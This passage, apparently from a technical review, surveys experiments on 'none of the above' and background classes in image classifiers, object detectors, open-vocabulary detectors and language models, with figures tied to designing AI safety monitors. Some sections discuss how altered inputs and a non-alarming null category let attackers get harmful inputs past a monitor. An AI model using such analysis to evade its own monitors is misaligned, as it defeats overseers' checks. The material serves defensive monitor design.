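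These rates are low partly because the task is hard. Even with no threshold, the protocol 1 networks named the right breed for only about 68 percent of the dogs. But rejection causes most of the loss. For the network trained without negatives, setting the threshold to reject 99 percent of the other four-legged animals lowered the share of correctly labeled dogs by about 49 percentage points.

The results for protocol 1 match the theory closely. Compared with ignoring negatives, the entropic loss gained 41 points on known negatives but only 9 on unseen unknowns, while the background class gained 18 and 5 points respectively. A team that tested its monitor only on new examples of its own negatives would greatly overestimate the benefit.

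In protocol 2, the background class did worse on unseen unknowns than training without negatives, at 15 percent against 19. The density ratio from the previous section suggests why. The extra output learned to separate some hunting dogs from others. That distinction has little to do with cats, so nothing in training raises the "none" score for a cat. The extra output also competes for images of the listed breeds, which look much like the negatives, and accuracy with no threshold fell from 68 to 66 percent.

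The four-point drop is not a firm result, because the background class also did worse than ignoring negatives with two of the other scoring rules but did better with the remaining two. Bisgin and colleagues suggest that, in general, the background class does poorly because it forces all negatives into a separate region of feature space, however different they are from one another. The entropic loss only requires short vectors, which unfamiliar images tend to have anyway.

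They also point out that the comparison was not quite fair. Negatives usually outnumber the images of any one listed category, so the team gave them less weight when training the background class:

$$w_c = \frac{N}{C\,N_c}$$

Here $w_c$ is the weight of each image in category *c*, *N* is the total number of training images, *C* is the number of outputs and $N_c$ is the number of images in the category. Suppose there are three listed categories with 1,000 images each, plus 3,000 negatives. Each image in a listed category then gets a weight of 1.5 and each negative a weight of 0.5, so the negatives carry a quarter of the total weight. For the entropic loss, every image had a weight of 1, so in this example the negatives would carry half. Some of the entropic loss's lead may therefore come from giving negatives more weight. Bisgin and colleagues left a test of intermediate weights to future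 work.

The scoring rule often mattered more than the negatives. On the unseen unknowns of protocol 1, a network trained without negatives rose from 32 to 50 percent when the team applied the threshold to its raw scores instead of its probabilities. It reached 55.4 percent with OpenMax, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average for its category. With PROSER, which creates artificial negatives by blending the features of two listed categories, no cutoff could hold false positives to 1 percent. The best network trained on real negatives reached 58.6 percent.

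With the best scoring rule for each, real negatives therefore added about 3 points on the unseen unknowns of protocol 1, less than 1 point in protocol 2 (28.7 percent against 28.0) and almost 5 in protocol 3 (29.4 against 24.6). The largest gain came where the negatives belonged to the same groups as the unknowns, which fits the theory, although all three gains are small.

All of these figures are somewhat optimistic for deployment, because the researchers computed each threshold from the unfamiliar test images. An engineer can't set a threshold using unfamiliar inputs that haven't arrived yet, and a threshold tuned on known negatives may let through far more than 1 percent of other kinds of unfamiliar input.

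### A diagnosis experiment

The background class did better in an earlier experiment on medical records. *Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (2019) used an expert system that links diseases to their signs to simulate patients with five to eight symptoms each. The listed categories were 160 very common diseases, with 1,000 simulated cases each. The negatives came from 160 other diseases chosen at random, with about 100 cases each. To make the unseen unknowns hard, the researchers picked a disease with similar findings for each listed disease, such as melanoma for actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by sun exposure.

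| False positive rate | Negatives ignored | Background class | Entropic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 89.5% | 92.3% | 90.8% |
| 30% | 93.4% | 95.8% | 94.7% |

At a 10 percent false positive rate, the background class gained 4.5 points over ignoring negatives, while the entropic loss gained almost nothing. The researchers repeated the training with three random sets of negatives, and the results varied by about a point or less.

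The ranking of the methods depended on how the system was assembled. In a second experiment, the data were split among four simulated clinics that could not share records. A model was trained at each clinic, and then a small network was trained to combine the four models. When the clinics' models had seen no negatives, training the combining network with the entropic loss gave 76.2 percent at the 10 percent false positive rate, compared with 72.8 percent with a background class and 73.9 percent with neither.

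The protection varied from case to case. The combined system trained without negatives diagnosed a tetanus patient, whose disease was not on its list, with whiplash at 95 percent confidence. The version with a background class correctly answered "none of the above". But both systems diagnosed viral pneumonia with more than 99 percent confidence in a newborn who had Addison disease, a failure of the adrenal glands. The version with the entropic loss rejected both cases.

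### The 2026 reversal

By 2024 the evidence on images favored the entropic loss. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) instead found that the background class performed better. The study used the same three ImageNet protocols as the 2024 comparison, and all four of that comparison's authors worked on it.

The study compared two methods that ignore negatives with three that use them: a background class, the Objectosphere loss and outlier exposure. It did not test the entropic loss by that name, but outlier exposure is a close stand-in because it has the same target for negatives. On a small benchmark with four listed categories, every method that used negatives beat those that didn't, by up to 5.9 points. On protocols 2 and 3, outlier exposure and the Objectosphere loss did worse than ordinary training under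 most scoring rules, while the background class kept its gains with the same negatives.

Van den Bergh and colleagues trace the failure to the feature vectors. Both methods that performed worse shorten the vectors of negatives. If one of the negatives is a breed that looks much like a listed breed, the network can't shorten one breed's vectors without shortening the other's. The listed breed's vectors then end up near zero, mixed in with those of the negatives and other listed categories. The team calls this magnitude collapse. No scoring rule can repair it, because the information that distinguished those images has been lost.

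The effect also appeared on handwritten digits when the negatives were chosen to look like the digits 1 and 9. With outlier exposure and the Objectosphere loss, the correct-classification rate for the digit 1 fell to between 58 and 89 percent, depending on the combination, while digits without a lookalike stayed above 96 percent. An average over all digits would hide this drop. In a monitor, the equivalent would be one harm category that stops working without anyone noticing, because somebody added negatives that resemble it.

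A background class prevents the collapse because it trains the network to give negatives a high probability of "none", which short feature vectors can't produce. With 100 outputs, for example, a score has to lead every other score by about 9.2 to guarantee a probability of 99 percent. The lead equals the length of the feature vector times a factor that training keeps small, so the vector has to be long. Negatives get long vectors too, but these point in a different direction from those of the known classes.

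The background class also worked well with scoring rules that take vector length into account. On protocol 3, these rules raised its results by up to 8.3 points but lowered those of the Objectosphere loss by up to 1.2 points. The team saw broadly the same pattern on protocol 2 when it replaced its usual network with a transformer.

The same protocols favored the entropic loss in 2024 and the background class in 2026, but the two studies used different training procedures and measures. In 2026, Van den Bergh and colleagues mainly used the average correct-classification rate over all false positive rates, plus an accuracy figure at one operating threshold that counts familiar and unfamiliar images equally. The average includes false positive rates of 30 or 50 percent, which would give a monitor's reviewers far too many false alarms, so the 2024 figures at 1 percent are closer to what a monitor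 needs. However, the 2026 study explains why equal-score methods fail when negatives resemble a listed category, and these hard negatives are the ones a monitor most needs to learn from. Outlier exposure and the Objectosphere loss still separated familiar from unfamiliar images well under plain softmax scores. Part of their drop in performance came from confusing the listed categories with one another, which is a milder error for a monitor that sends every alarm to the same reviewer.

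The study also undermines much of the earlier evidence, including most of the 2018 experiments. It concludes that results on small benchmarks with negatives don't predict results on large ones, because the small benchmarks rarely contain negatives that resemble a listed category.

Other recent work has looked for ways to avoid choosing negatives. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) report in *BackMix* that methods which train on outside images are very sensitive to the images chosen. They suspected that backgrounds cause part of the problem. A network that has only seen fish in water may reject a fish on a road, or accept anything in water as a fish. They trained networks on 12 kinds of object and tested them with familiar objects on unfamiliar backgrounds. After ordinary training, the AUROC for telling these from unknown objects was 0.59. Training on objects pasted onto random backgrounds from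 other pictures raised it to 0.84, and raised accuracy on the familiar objects from 69 to 87 percent. The method mostly fixed false rejections caused by unfamiliar backgrounds, since on unaltered photographs the AUROC rose only from 0.67 to 0.70 and accuracy fell from 80 to 76 percent.

*Drainage* (2025) ran open-set tests using an extra output with a constant score, much like the one Matan's group described in 1990. The researchers removed four categories from the training set and treated them as unknown. The method scored 72.4 on small photographs, compared with 67.3 for ordinary training, and 92.3 on house numbers, compared with 91.0. The gains are modest, but using a constant score doesn't require collecting negative examples.

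Van den Bergh and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch, partly because a pretrained network's training data may have included the categories that the test treats as unknown. Their ranking may therefore not hold for classifiers built on large pretrained models. The results with negative words in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* suggested that such models can already contain useful information about things outside the list.

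### Null labels for altered images

Adversarial examples, unlike the images in the experiments described so far, have been deliberately altered, often so slightly that a person hardly notices, to make a classifier give the wrong label. The classifier can give that label with very high confidence, so a confidence threshold offers little protection.

Some researchers blame the amount of feature space each category occupies. Cho and Choo (2022), in *Towards Accurate Open-Set Recognition via Background-Class Regularization*, note that earlier methods of training on negatives still assign infinitely wide regions to the known categories, as a plain threshold does. In their design, each category has an anchor point in feature space, and training pushes negatives outside a boundary around every anchor. A null label is a simpler way to cover the remaining space, and two studies used one to classify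 altered images.

Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, added a "NULL" output and trained it on altered images. They didn't want the classifier to reject every slightly unusual picture, so they made the target depend on the amount of alteration:

1. They trained the network briefly on clean images.
2. For each amount of alteration, they measured the share of validation images that the network already got wrong at that amount or less. This share became the target probability for the null label.
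3. They trained the network on a mixture of clean and altered images, dividing the remaining probability between the true label and the others.

The target for the true label is $q(1-p_{null})$, where $p_{null}$ is the target for the null label and $q$ is the true label's target on a clean image, set to 0.9 for digits. If the classifier fails on half the validation images at some amount of alteration, the target for a digit altered that much is 50 percent null, 45 percent the true digit and about 0.6 percent for each of the other nine digits. The network thus learns to shift probability from the true digit to the null label, rather than to a wrong digit, as the alteration grows.

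The null label barely affected accuracy on clean images. Accuracy was 99.5 percent on digits, slightly higher than the ordinary network's, and 97.4 percent on 43 kinds of traffic sign, compared with 97.8 percent for the ordinary network. Altered digits made for other classifiers never caused the network to give a wrong digit, and altered traffic signs caused errors less than 10 percent of the time. Most of the misclassified signs were moderately altered, since the network tended to classify lightly altered signs correctly and reject heavily altered ones. Hosseini and colleagues also tried training with equal probabilities and a confidence threshold, the approach behind the entropic loss. This helped, but they report a worse balance between accuracy and detection.

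These tests covered only attackers who could not see inside the classifier. The zero for digits therefore applies only to the altered images tested and does not rule out others that would work.

In *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, Roos (2020) trained digit classifiers with a null class. Half of the training data was artificial negatives of three kinds: random noise, averages of two different digits, and single digits cut into square tiles and shuffled. The training data included no images altered to fool a classifier. Roos trained a classifier on each combination of these kinds, plus a baseline without negatives, and repeated the whole set 30 times.

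Noise alone helped only a little with digit images, although it had worked well in Roos's first demonstration, which used images of three pixels. In that small space, random noise covered the gaps and shrank each category to a tight region around its examples. A digit image has 784 pixels and more than 10^1888 possible versions, so random samples almost never land near a digit. The averaged and shuffled digits worked much better because they lie close to the real ones, which made them hard negatives that nobody had to collect.

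The best of these networks almost never gave an altered digit the wrong label, and their accuracy on clean digits stayed near 99 percent. They avoided wrong labels mainly by rejecting altered images. Beyond a fairly small amount of alteration, they put nearly all of the images in the null class, including many that a person could easily read, which count as false rejections under the definitions used here. Roos made the altered images with the baseline network, so this experiment too gives little evidence about attacks aimed at the null-trained network itself.

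### Why detecting altered images is hard

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that if computing time is unlimited, spotting a manipulated image is at most modestly easier than working out what it originally showed: the size of alteration that can be handled differs by no more than a factor of two.

Call the largest permitted alteration ε. A detector is robust for an image if it labels the original correctly and, for every version within distance ε, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr shows how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects and is correct for every alteration up to ε/2:

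1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all the images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts.
3. Use the label of the image found.

The search always succeeds, because the original lies within ε/2 of the altered image and the detector accepts originals. The label is always correct, because any image the search finds lies within ε/2 of the altered image and therefore within ε of the original, and at that distance the detector correctly labels every image it accepts. The same reasoning explains why a code that can detect a given number of transmission errors can correct half as many.

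The search would take far too long to run in practice, but the proof is useful for checking published claims. A claim about a detector implies that a classifier could reach the same accuracy at half the distance, and researchers know much more about how well classifiers perform. For example, one detector for small photographs had a claimed robust accuracy of 75 percent at a distance of 2.9. By the proof, that implies a classifier with 75 percent accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30 percent. The claims for 12 of the 14 published defenses that Tramèr checked implied classifiers far better than any that existed.

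A slow classifier could in principle beat the fast ones, so the proof alone doesn't show that these claims were false. Tramèr considers a breakthrough unlikely because the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. Most of the 14 teams had tested their detectors against a fixed set of altered images and assumed the results would hold for all others. Many similar defenses failed completely once attackers took the detector into account.

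The factor of two fits well with the accuracy figures that researchers could prove mathematically. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39 percent on small photographs when each pixel could change by up to 4 steps out of 255. A detector with a reject option had nearly the same guaranteed accuracy, 37 percent, when each pixel could change by up to 8 steps.

The studies by Hosseini's group and Roos were not among the 14, but they also count rejecting an altered image as a success, which makes detection look easier. That is reasonable if somebody then examines the image, and Hosseini and colleagues treat a null label as a sign of suspicious activity. But if a monitor's null category raises no alarm, an attacker succeeds by getting a harmful input labeled "none". Such a monitor would have to recognize altered harmful inputs as harmful over the full distance ε, so the reject option would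 not make its task easier.

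## Experiments with object detectors: background regions and missing category names

An object detector must find every listed object in a picture and draw a box around it, and it assigns most of the regions it examines to the background class. Engineers usually treat any region that annotators left without a box as a training example of background, rather than collecting examples by hand, but some of those regions contain real objects.

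### How a detector uses its background class

Wu, Bodla and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Sampling for Robust Object Detection*, describe how this works in Faster R-CNN, a widely used design with two networks:

1. The first network covers the picture with hundreds of thousands of candidate boxes and passes on those most likely to contain an object of some kind.
2. The second network gives each remaining region a probability for every listed category and for background.
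3. The detector reports each region whose probability for a listed category clears a cutoff.

During training, the correct answer for a region depends on its overlap with the boxes that annotators drew. The usual measure is intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one of them}}$$

If a region's IoU with an annotated pedestrian is above 0.5, its target is "pedestrian"; otherwise it is "background". A box 100 pixels square, shifted 20 pixels sideways from an annotated box of the same size, has an IoU of 0.67. With a 50-pixel shift, the IoU is 0.33, so the region counts as background even though it contains half the pedestrian.

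Step 3 differs from the monitor in the first section, where the highest score won. In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) note that these detectors compare each category's probability with the cutoff separately, because background often outscores the correct category even on a real object. A region with 60 percent for background and 35 percent for pedestrian still produces a detection at a cutoff of 30 percent. The background class prevents detections by taking probability away from the listed categories, and it can do this without having the highest probability.

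Background regions so outnumber the rest that a network could do well in training by always predicting "background". Engineers correct for this imbalance by sampling, which trains the network on a fixed number of regions from each picture, or by weighting, which uses many more regions but makes the easy ones count for little. A common form of weighting, focal loss, multiplies the usual loss by $(1-p)^2$, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the correct category. If the network assigns 99 percent to background for a patch of sky, that patch gets a weight of 0.0001, while a region at 50 percent gets 0.25.

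Some detectors have no background output. RetinaNet gives each category its own yes/no output. Detectors in the YOLO family first compute an "objectness" score, which their designers describe as the probability that a region contains a listed object. Dhamija and colleagues found that this score is also high for many objects outside the list.

### Real objects trained as background

When a pedestrian in a training image is unlabeled, the detector loses one example of a pedestrian and also trains on that pedestrian as an example of background. Wu and colleagues separated these two effects by deleting annotations from PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs with 20 categories. In one version, regions over the deleted objects became background, as they would in practice. In another, training skipped those regions, so the only remaining effect was the loss of examples.

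The scores below are average precision (AP), averaged over the categories. To compute AP, researchers rank the detections by confidence and check how many are correct at each point down the list. A score of 100 means the detector found every real object and ranked it above every false detection.

| Annotations deleted | Unlabeled objects become background | Training skips them | Soft sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
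| None | 81.3 | | |
| 30% | 76.8 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| 40% | 74.6 | 77.5 | 76.8 |
| 50% | 69.1 | 74.5 | 73.5 |

With 30 percent of the annotations missing, AP fell by 4.5 points. About 2.0 points of that came from having fewer examples and 2.5 from training the detector to treat real objects as background. With 50 percent missing, the two losses were 6.7 and 5.4 points, respectively.

Wu and colleagues were surprised that the drop was so small. Even on the training pictures, the detector trained without 30 percent of the annotations scored 84, so it still found many of the objects it had been trained to treat as background. But it gave real objects lower scores, and the gap between the two detectors widened as the cutoff rose. AP depends on how detections are ranked, so it barely reflects this change. Suppose a pedestrian's score falls from 0.80 to 0.55 and a bush's from 0.20 to 0.05. The pedestrian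 still ranks above the bush, but a car with a cutoff of 0.60 no longer reports the pedestrian. Wu's group therefore advises engineers to tune the cutoff for each category when labels are missing.

Object detection datasets are often missing labels. *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (2020) cites estimates that annotators labeled 83 percent of the objects in COCO, a standard dataset with 80 categories, and 43 percent in the much larger Open Images V4. Its examples from several datasets include unlabeled people in COCO and two unlabeled nodules in a medical scan. The paper proposes treating a region without a label as unknown instead of negative.

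Weighting can make the problem worse. If the detector gives an unlabeled pedestrian a 90 percent probability for "pedestrian" and 10 percent for "background", focal loss counts this as a large error and gives it a weight of 0.81, about 8,000 times that of the patch of sky. Training then puts the most weight on objects that the detector recognized correctly but the annotators failed to label.

Soft sampling reduces the weight of regions whose labels are doubtful. The weight depends on *o*, the region's overlap with a labeled object:

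$$w(o) = 0.25 + 0.75\,e^{-50e^{-20o}}$$

A region that touches no labeled object gets a weight of 0.25, one with an overlap of 0.2 gets 0.55, and one with an overlap of 0.3 gets 0.91. Regions close to a labeled object are the safest negatives because a second, unlabeled object rarely sits in the same place. The method recovered 1.5 of the 2.5 points lost at 30 percent and 4.4 of the 5.4 lost at 50 percent. A cruder remedy that dropped every region without some overlap did worse than standard training at 30 percent (74.7) but better at 50 percent (71.4). It discarded too many useful negatives, such as a bottle that looks like a pedestrian but isn't next to a labeled object.

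In *Solving Missing-Annotation Object Detection with Background Recalibration Loss*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) developed a similar remedy for single-network detectors, which they consider more vulnerable to missing labels than Faster R-CNN.

### Unfamiliar objects

The background class also has to handle unseen unknowns, such as an animal missing from the training pictures. Dhamija and colleagues trained two detectors on the 20 PASCAL VOC categories, which include cows and horses but not elephants. In a picture of an elephant, Faster R-CNN reported a cow with a score of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93. RetinaNet, which has no background output, reported a cow with 0.77.

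Dhamija's group argued that standard tests hide the errors detectors make on unfamiliar objects. Those tests count false detections but don't separate the ones caused by unfamiliar objects from the ones caused by random textures, and nearly every test picture contains an object on the detector's list. Suppose a detector makes 100 reports on such pictures and 80 are correct. If we add pictures that contain only unfamiliar objects and it makes 25 more reports, its precision falls from 80 to 64 percent. The detector hasn't changed, so the 80 percent figure applies only to pictures chosen to contain listed objects. The group proposed the first test protocol for detectors that includes unfamiliar objects.

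Such a test needs pictures that contain no listed objects. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) checked a widely used set and found that about 13 percent of the objects detected in its "unfamiliar" pictures belonged to listed categories. The test penalized detectors for finding these objects, such as the cars in one picture, so it penalized better detectors more.

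The same team retrained detectors on the hard negatives that theory recommends, which are unfamiliar objects that resemble listed ones, with "background" as the correct answer. False detections on unfamiliar pictures fell by 72 to 91 percent, depending on the detector and the list of categories. Those pictures were chosen to have no listed objects, so the test didn't measure whether the retrained detectors also miss more listed objects, such as real cars. That should be measured separately, because some methods of training on lookalikes in the image experiments worsened recognition of the listed category they resembled.

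A larger background class also gives no warning about an unfamiliar object that matters, such as a sofa on a motorway. Many add-on methods score each detection as familiar or unfamiliar, but they can't score a region that the detector has already ignored. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) adds an output for unfamiliar objects and trains it on street pictures with artificial unfamiliar objects inserted. This output is a catch-all category because the detector still draws a box around the object.

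### When the categories are words

Newer detectors take their list of categories as text. A user types "bowl" or "missing person", and the detector looks for that without retraining. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) showed in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that the words in the query still act as a fixed list. The models they tested often labelled an object that wasn't in the query with one of the query's names. When they tuned a model to find most real objects, its precision was very low, and a model tuned for high precision missed many objects. Adding more names to the query did not solve the problem.

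*Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) reports an example of this trade-off. Grounding DINO, one of these detectors, worked well when the researchers knew that the named object was in the picture but produced false detections when it might be absent. They switched to OWLv2, which made fewer false detections but missed more real objects.

OWLv2 processes words and pictures separately and then compares each region with each name, much like a set of yes/no outputs. Grounding DINO instead mixes information from the words into its description of every region before it scores anything. It does this with attention, an operation that uses softmax to divide weight among the words, so the weights sum to one. Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf (2026), in *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors*, argue that this is why Grounding DINO can confidently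 report a tractor in a photograph of a golden retriever. If "tractor" is the only word in the query, the description of every part of the dog has to include some information about tractors. This resembles the forced match from the first section, except that it happens inside the network, before any category gets a score.

Ruis and colleagues queried detectors with one category at a time, including categories that annotators had confirmed were absent. One version of the detector LLMDet made 2.4 false detections per absent category at a score cutoff of 0.25. To prevent such errors, they add a few meaningless tokens, called attention sinks, to the query. The sinks can absorb the attention weight that would otherwise go to an absent category such as "tractor". If a sink gets the highest score for a region, the program discards the detection. The sinks serve as a "none of the above" option and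 require no training.

To compare the systems fairly, the researchers raised each detector's cutoff until it made only 5 false detections per 100 absent categories, then measured AP on the real objects that remained. A small version of LLMDet scored 14.0 without sinks and 32.6 with them. Because the rate of false detections was the same, a different cutoff alone can't explain the gain. The sinks also made the detectors miss some real objects. When false detections were ignored, AP fell from 39.6 to 35.9 for a small Grounding DINO and from 33.3 to 30.2 for GLIP, an older detector, mostly because weak but correct detections dropped below the cutoff. A retrained variant of Grounding DINO instead gained 1.9 points.

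### Searching a forest for people

A rescue team flying a drone under the trees can prompt its detector with only "person" or also with the names of things a lost hiker could have dropped. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this choice in *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*. They photographed clothes, hats, shoes, gloves and bags on forest floors and combined these photographs with an existing collection of images of people in forests. Their test set had 14,980 images and 20,895 people.

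The false-alarm test used 4,400 images without people, 180 of which had no belongings either. Even with all five kinds of belongings in the query, GLIP made about 21 false "person" detections per image at a cutoff of 0.25, with at least one in every image. OmDet-Turbo made false detections in 43 percent of the images, Grounding DINO in 27 percent, and OWLv2 in none.

The table compares the two queries at the same cutoff. The adapted versions had extra training on forest images. The last column gives the largest share of correctly detected people that the detector lost when the researchers added one or more belongings to the query.

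| Detector | False "person" detections, query "person" | With belongings named | Real people lost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, original | 3,977 | 1,467 | 2.3% |
| Grounding DINO, adapted | 5,172 | 301 | 0.8% |
| GLIP, original | 89,942 | 91,457 | 1.5% |
| GLIP, adapted | 27,913 | 3,172 | 0.2% |
| OmDet-Turbo, original | 3,686 | 2,642 | 6.8% |
| OmDet-Turbo, adapted | 3,790 | 1,375 | 1.0% |
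| OWLv2, original | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| OWLv2, adapted | 216 | 216 | 0% |

Adding the names of belongings to the query helped most where the detector had falsely detected them as people. With the query "person", 74 percent of the original Grounding DINO's false detections overlapped a jacket, bag or other annotated item, compared with 6 percent of the original GLIP's. Most of GLIP's false detections were patches of forest, which no name in the longer query described.

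Kim and colleagues caution that relabeling is only part of the explanation. The adapted GLIP made about 25,000 fewer false detections with the longer query, but only about 4,000 of these had overlapped belongings, so the extra words must also have changed how it scored ordinary forest. The large gains for adapted models may also partly reflect their training, since every adaptation image came with the full list of six names and the models were never given "person" alone as a query during adaptation.

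The number of people missed because of the full list varied by detector. Counting detections with any score, the original Grounding DINO missed about 184 people it had found with "person" alone and found 67 new ones. The adapted GLIP missed about 4 and found about 370 new ones. The losses grew as the score cutoff rose. At 0.5, the original OmDet-Turbo lost up to 36 percent of the people it had found with "person" alone, compared with 2.3 percent after adaptation. Some of the missed people were still boxed but labeled "clothes" or "bag", and a searcher might check those boxes later or not at all.

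OWLv2's zero for false alarms is less impressive than it looks because its scores run low. At a cutoff of 0.5, the original version found none of the 20,895 people. It still ranked detections well, with the highest AP for people of the four original detectors (58.0), so a lower cutoff would suit it better. Comparing false alarms at one shared cutoff partly measures how each detector scales its scores.

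The choice of word mattered as well. Replacing "person" with "hiker" lowered the original GLIP's AP for people from 57 to 22.

### What an omitted name costs

In *The Cost of Omission*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how missing category names affect detection in ordinary photographs. For each of 5,000 COCO pictures, they chose eight of the 80 categories without looking at what the picture contained. They ran each detector once with only those eight names and once with all 80, discarding any detections outside the eight so that both runs were scored on the same categories. They measured AP50, which counts a detection as correct if its IoU with the real object is above 0.5.

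The large version of Grounding DINO scored 72.0 with all the names and 55.8 with eight names, a loss of 16.2 points. LLMDet lost 12.9 points. The three detectors that process pictures independently of the text, including OWLv2, changed by less than half a point. Two of the eight detectors that use the text earlier also had no measurable loss, so the design alone doesn't determine the outcome.

In one picture, Grounding DINO labeled a vase as a bowl because the query included "bowl" but not "vase". Zhang and colleagues call this a takeover. When the query contained eight category names, Grounding DINO gave a listed name to 52% of the objects whose categories were not listed, and LLMDet did so for 58%.

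The word "vase" helps even when it can't be the answer, because it changes how the detector represents the vase. The researchers tested this by adding names that the detector received as input but could not give as answers. Names of objects in the picture raised Grounding DINO's score by 12.4 points, while the same number of names of absent objects raised it by 0.7. They therefore ruled out, as the main cause, "vase" outscoring "bowl" and the program then discarding that detection.

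For a single attention operation, the effect of added words on a category's score is approximately

$$\Delta s \approx m\,(a_{\text{added}} - a_{\text{query}})$$

Here *m* is the share of a region's attention that goes to the added words, and each *a* measures how strongly that text raises the score. Suppose the original query raises the vase's "bowl" score with a strength of 2.0, the added word "vase" with 0.5, and a meaningless sink with 1.5. If the added text gets 40 percent of the attention, adding "vase" lowers the bowl score by 0.6, while adding the sink lowers it by 0.2. The formula also predicts that adding a name close to a listed category can lower the score of a real object in that category. Zhang's group found that extra names related to trains could suppress the detection of a real train.

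The team based their remedy, NoM, on these results. NoM uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to pick the eight best-fitting names for each picture from a bank of 1,203. It then uses a dictionary of word relations to remove names closely related to the query. The detector receives the remaining names but can report only the categories the user asked for. The team compared NoM with attention sinks and with a "CLIP veto", which uses CLIP to reject detections afterwards.

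| Method | Grounding DINO, AP50 | Takeovers per 100 | LLMDet, AP50 | Takeovers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight names only | 55.8 | 52 | 63.6 | 58 |
| CLIP veto | 51.8 | 41 | 60.6 | 47 |
| Attention sinks | 63.8 | 25 | 66.7 | 45 |
| NoM | 68.6 | 11 | 72.2 | 25 |
| NoM and sinks | 67.8 | 7 | 73.0 | 21 |
| All 80 names | 72.0 | | 76.5 | |

NoM recovered 79 percent of the loss for Grounding DINO and 66 percent for LLMDet. The veto reduced takeovers but lowered AP50, which fits the theory that a filter can reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Adding sinks to NoM further reduced Grounding DINO's takeovers but lowered its score by 0.8 points.

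NoM made detection worse when there was little to recover. When the query already contained all 80 names, it lowered Grounding DINO's score by 2.3 points and LLMDet's by 0.9. On a version of Grounding DINO trained on COCO, it recovered 22 real objects and lost 316. In a separate test with 20 listed categories, it reduced LLMDet's confusions of unfamiliar objects with listed ones from 21,544 to 17,654, but AP50 on the listed objects fell by 3.6 points, with 106 recovered and 217 lost.

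AP50 can rise even when a detector starts missing objects it previously found. Adding attention sinks to a small Grounding DINO raised AP50 by 4.0 points by removing false detections, but the detector found only 18 new objects and missed 63 that it had found before.

Longer lists had a different effect on Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that takes a picture as input and writes its detections as text. Zhang's group restricted its answers to the eight chosen categories and listed either those eight or all 80 in the prompt. The model found 564 real objects with the shorter list and 429 with the longer one. The extra names slightly improved its internal representation of the picture, but access to them while it wrote the answer hurt detection more than four times as much as this improvement helped.

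## Experiments that offer language models a "none of the above" option

A "none of the above" option in the prompt can serve as the null category for safety classifiers built on language models and for models that label the failures of AI agents. Most of the evidence on whether it works comes from exam questions, because researchers can delete the right answer and check whether the model chooses "none of the above".

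### Two tests that need each other

Suppose a monitor receives a phishing email, which belongs under "fraud". In the first test, researchers remove "fraud" from the list of categories, leaving "threat", "malware" and "none of the above". "None of the above" is now the right answer, and choosing "threat" or "malware" is a forced match. In the second test, they keep "fraud" on the list alongside "none of the above", so choosing "none of the above" is a false rejection.

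| Model | Chooses "none" when the right answer is missing | Chooses "none" when the right answer is listed |
|---|---|---|
| Never chooses "none" | 0% | 0% |
| Always chooses "none" | 100% | 100% |
| Chooses "none" at random, 60% of the time | 60% | 60% |
| Usually notices a missing answer | 90% | 5% |

Judged on one test alone, a model can look best even if its answers don't depend on whether the right option is listed. The model that always answers "none" looks best on the first test, and the one that never does looks best on the second. The gap between the two columns measures how well a model can tell whether the right option is listed. It is zero for the first three models and 85 points for the fourth.

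### Early results

In 2024, language models often chose a wrong label when the right one was missing. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) tested five models on three tasks: answering simple questions about children's stories, sorting bank customers' queries into 77 kinds, and choosing the equation that fits a gap in a research paper. The researchers first measured accuracy with the right answer listed, then replaced that answer with the option "none-of-them". The table gives the results for three of the models.

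| Task | Model | Accuracy, right answer listed | Chose "none", right answer missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | GPT-4o | 98.7% | 80.2% |
| Stories | Claude 3 Opus | 98.3% | 49.8% |
| Stories | Llama 3 8B | 94.2% | 43.1% |
| Bank queries | GPT-4o | 69.4% | 1.8% |
| Bank queries | Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 0.9% |
| Bank queries | Llama 3 8B | 42.5% | 2.1% |
| Equations | GPT-4o | 44.7% | 1.9% |
| Equations | Claude 3 Opus | 55.4% | 8.7% |
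| Equations | Llama 3 8B | 30.3% | 38.9% |

Four people answered a sample of the story questions and scored 100 percent with the right answer listed and 96 percent with it missing, so the task is easy for humans. The bank results look worst, but they may somewhat understate the models' ability, because deleting one label left 76 others, some of which probably described the query almost as well.

Llama 3 apparently chose "none" readily on this task whether or not that was the right answer, which may explain why it seemed much better than the other two models at noticing a missing equation. In the second test, the researchers kept the right equation and replaced a wrong one with "none". Llama 3's accuracy fell from 30 to 15 percent, while the accuracy of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus rose slightly.

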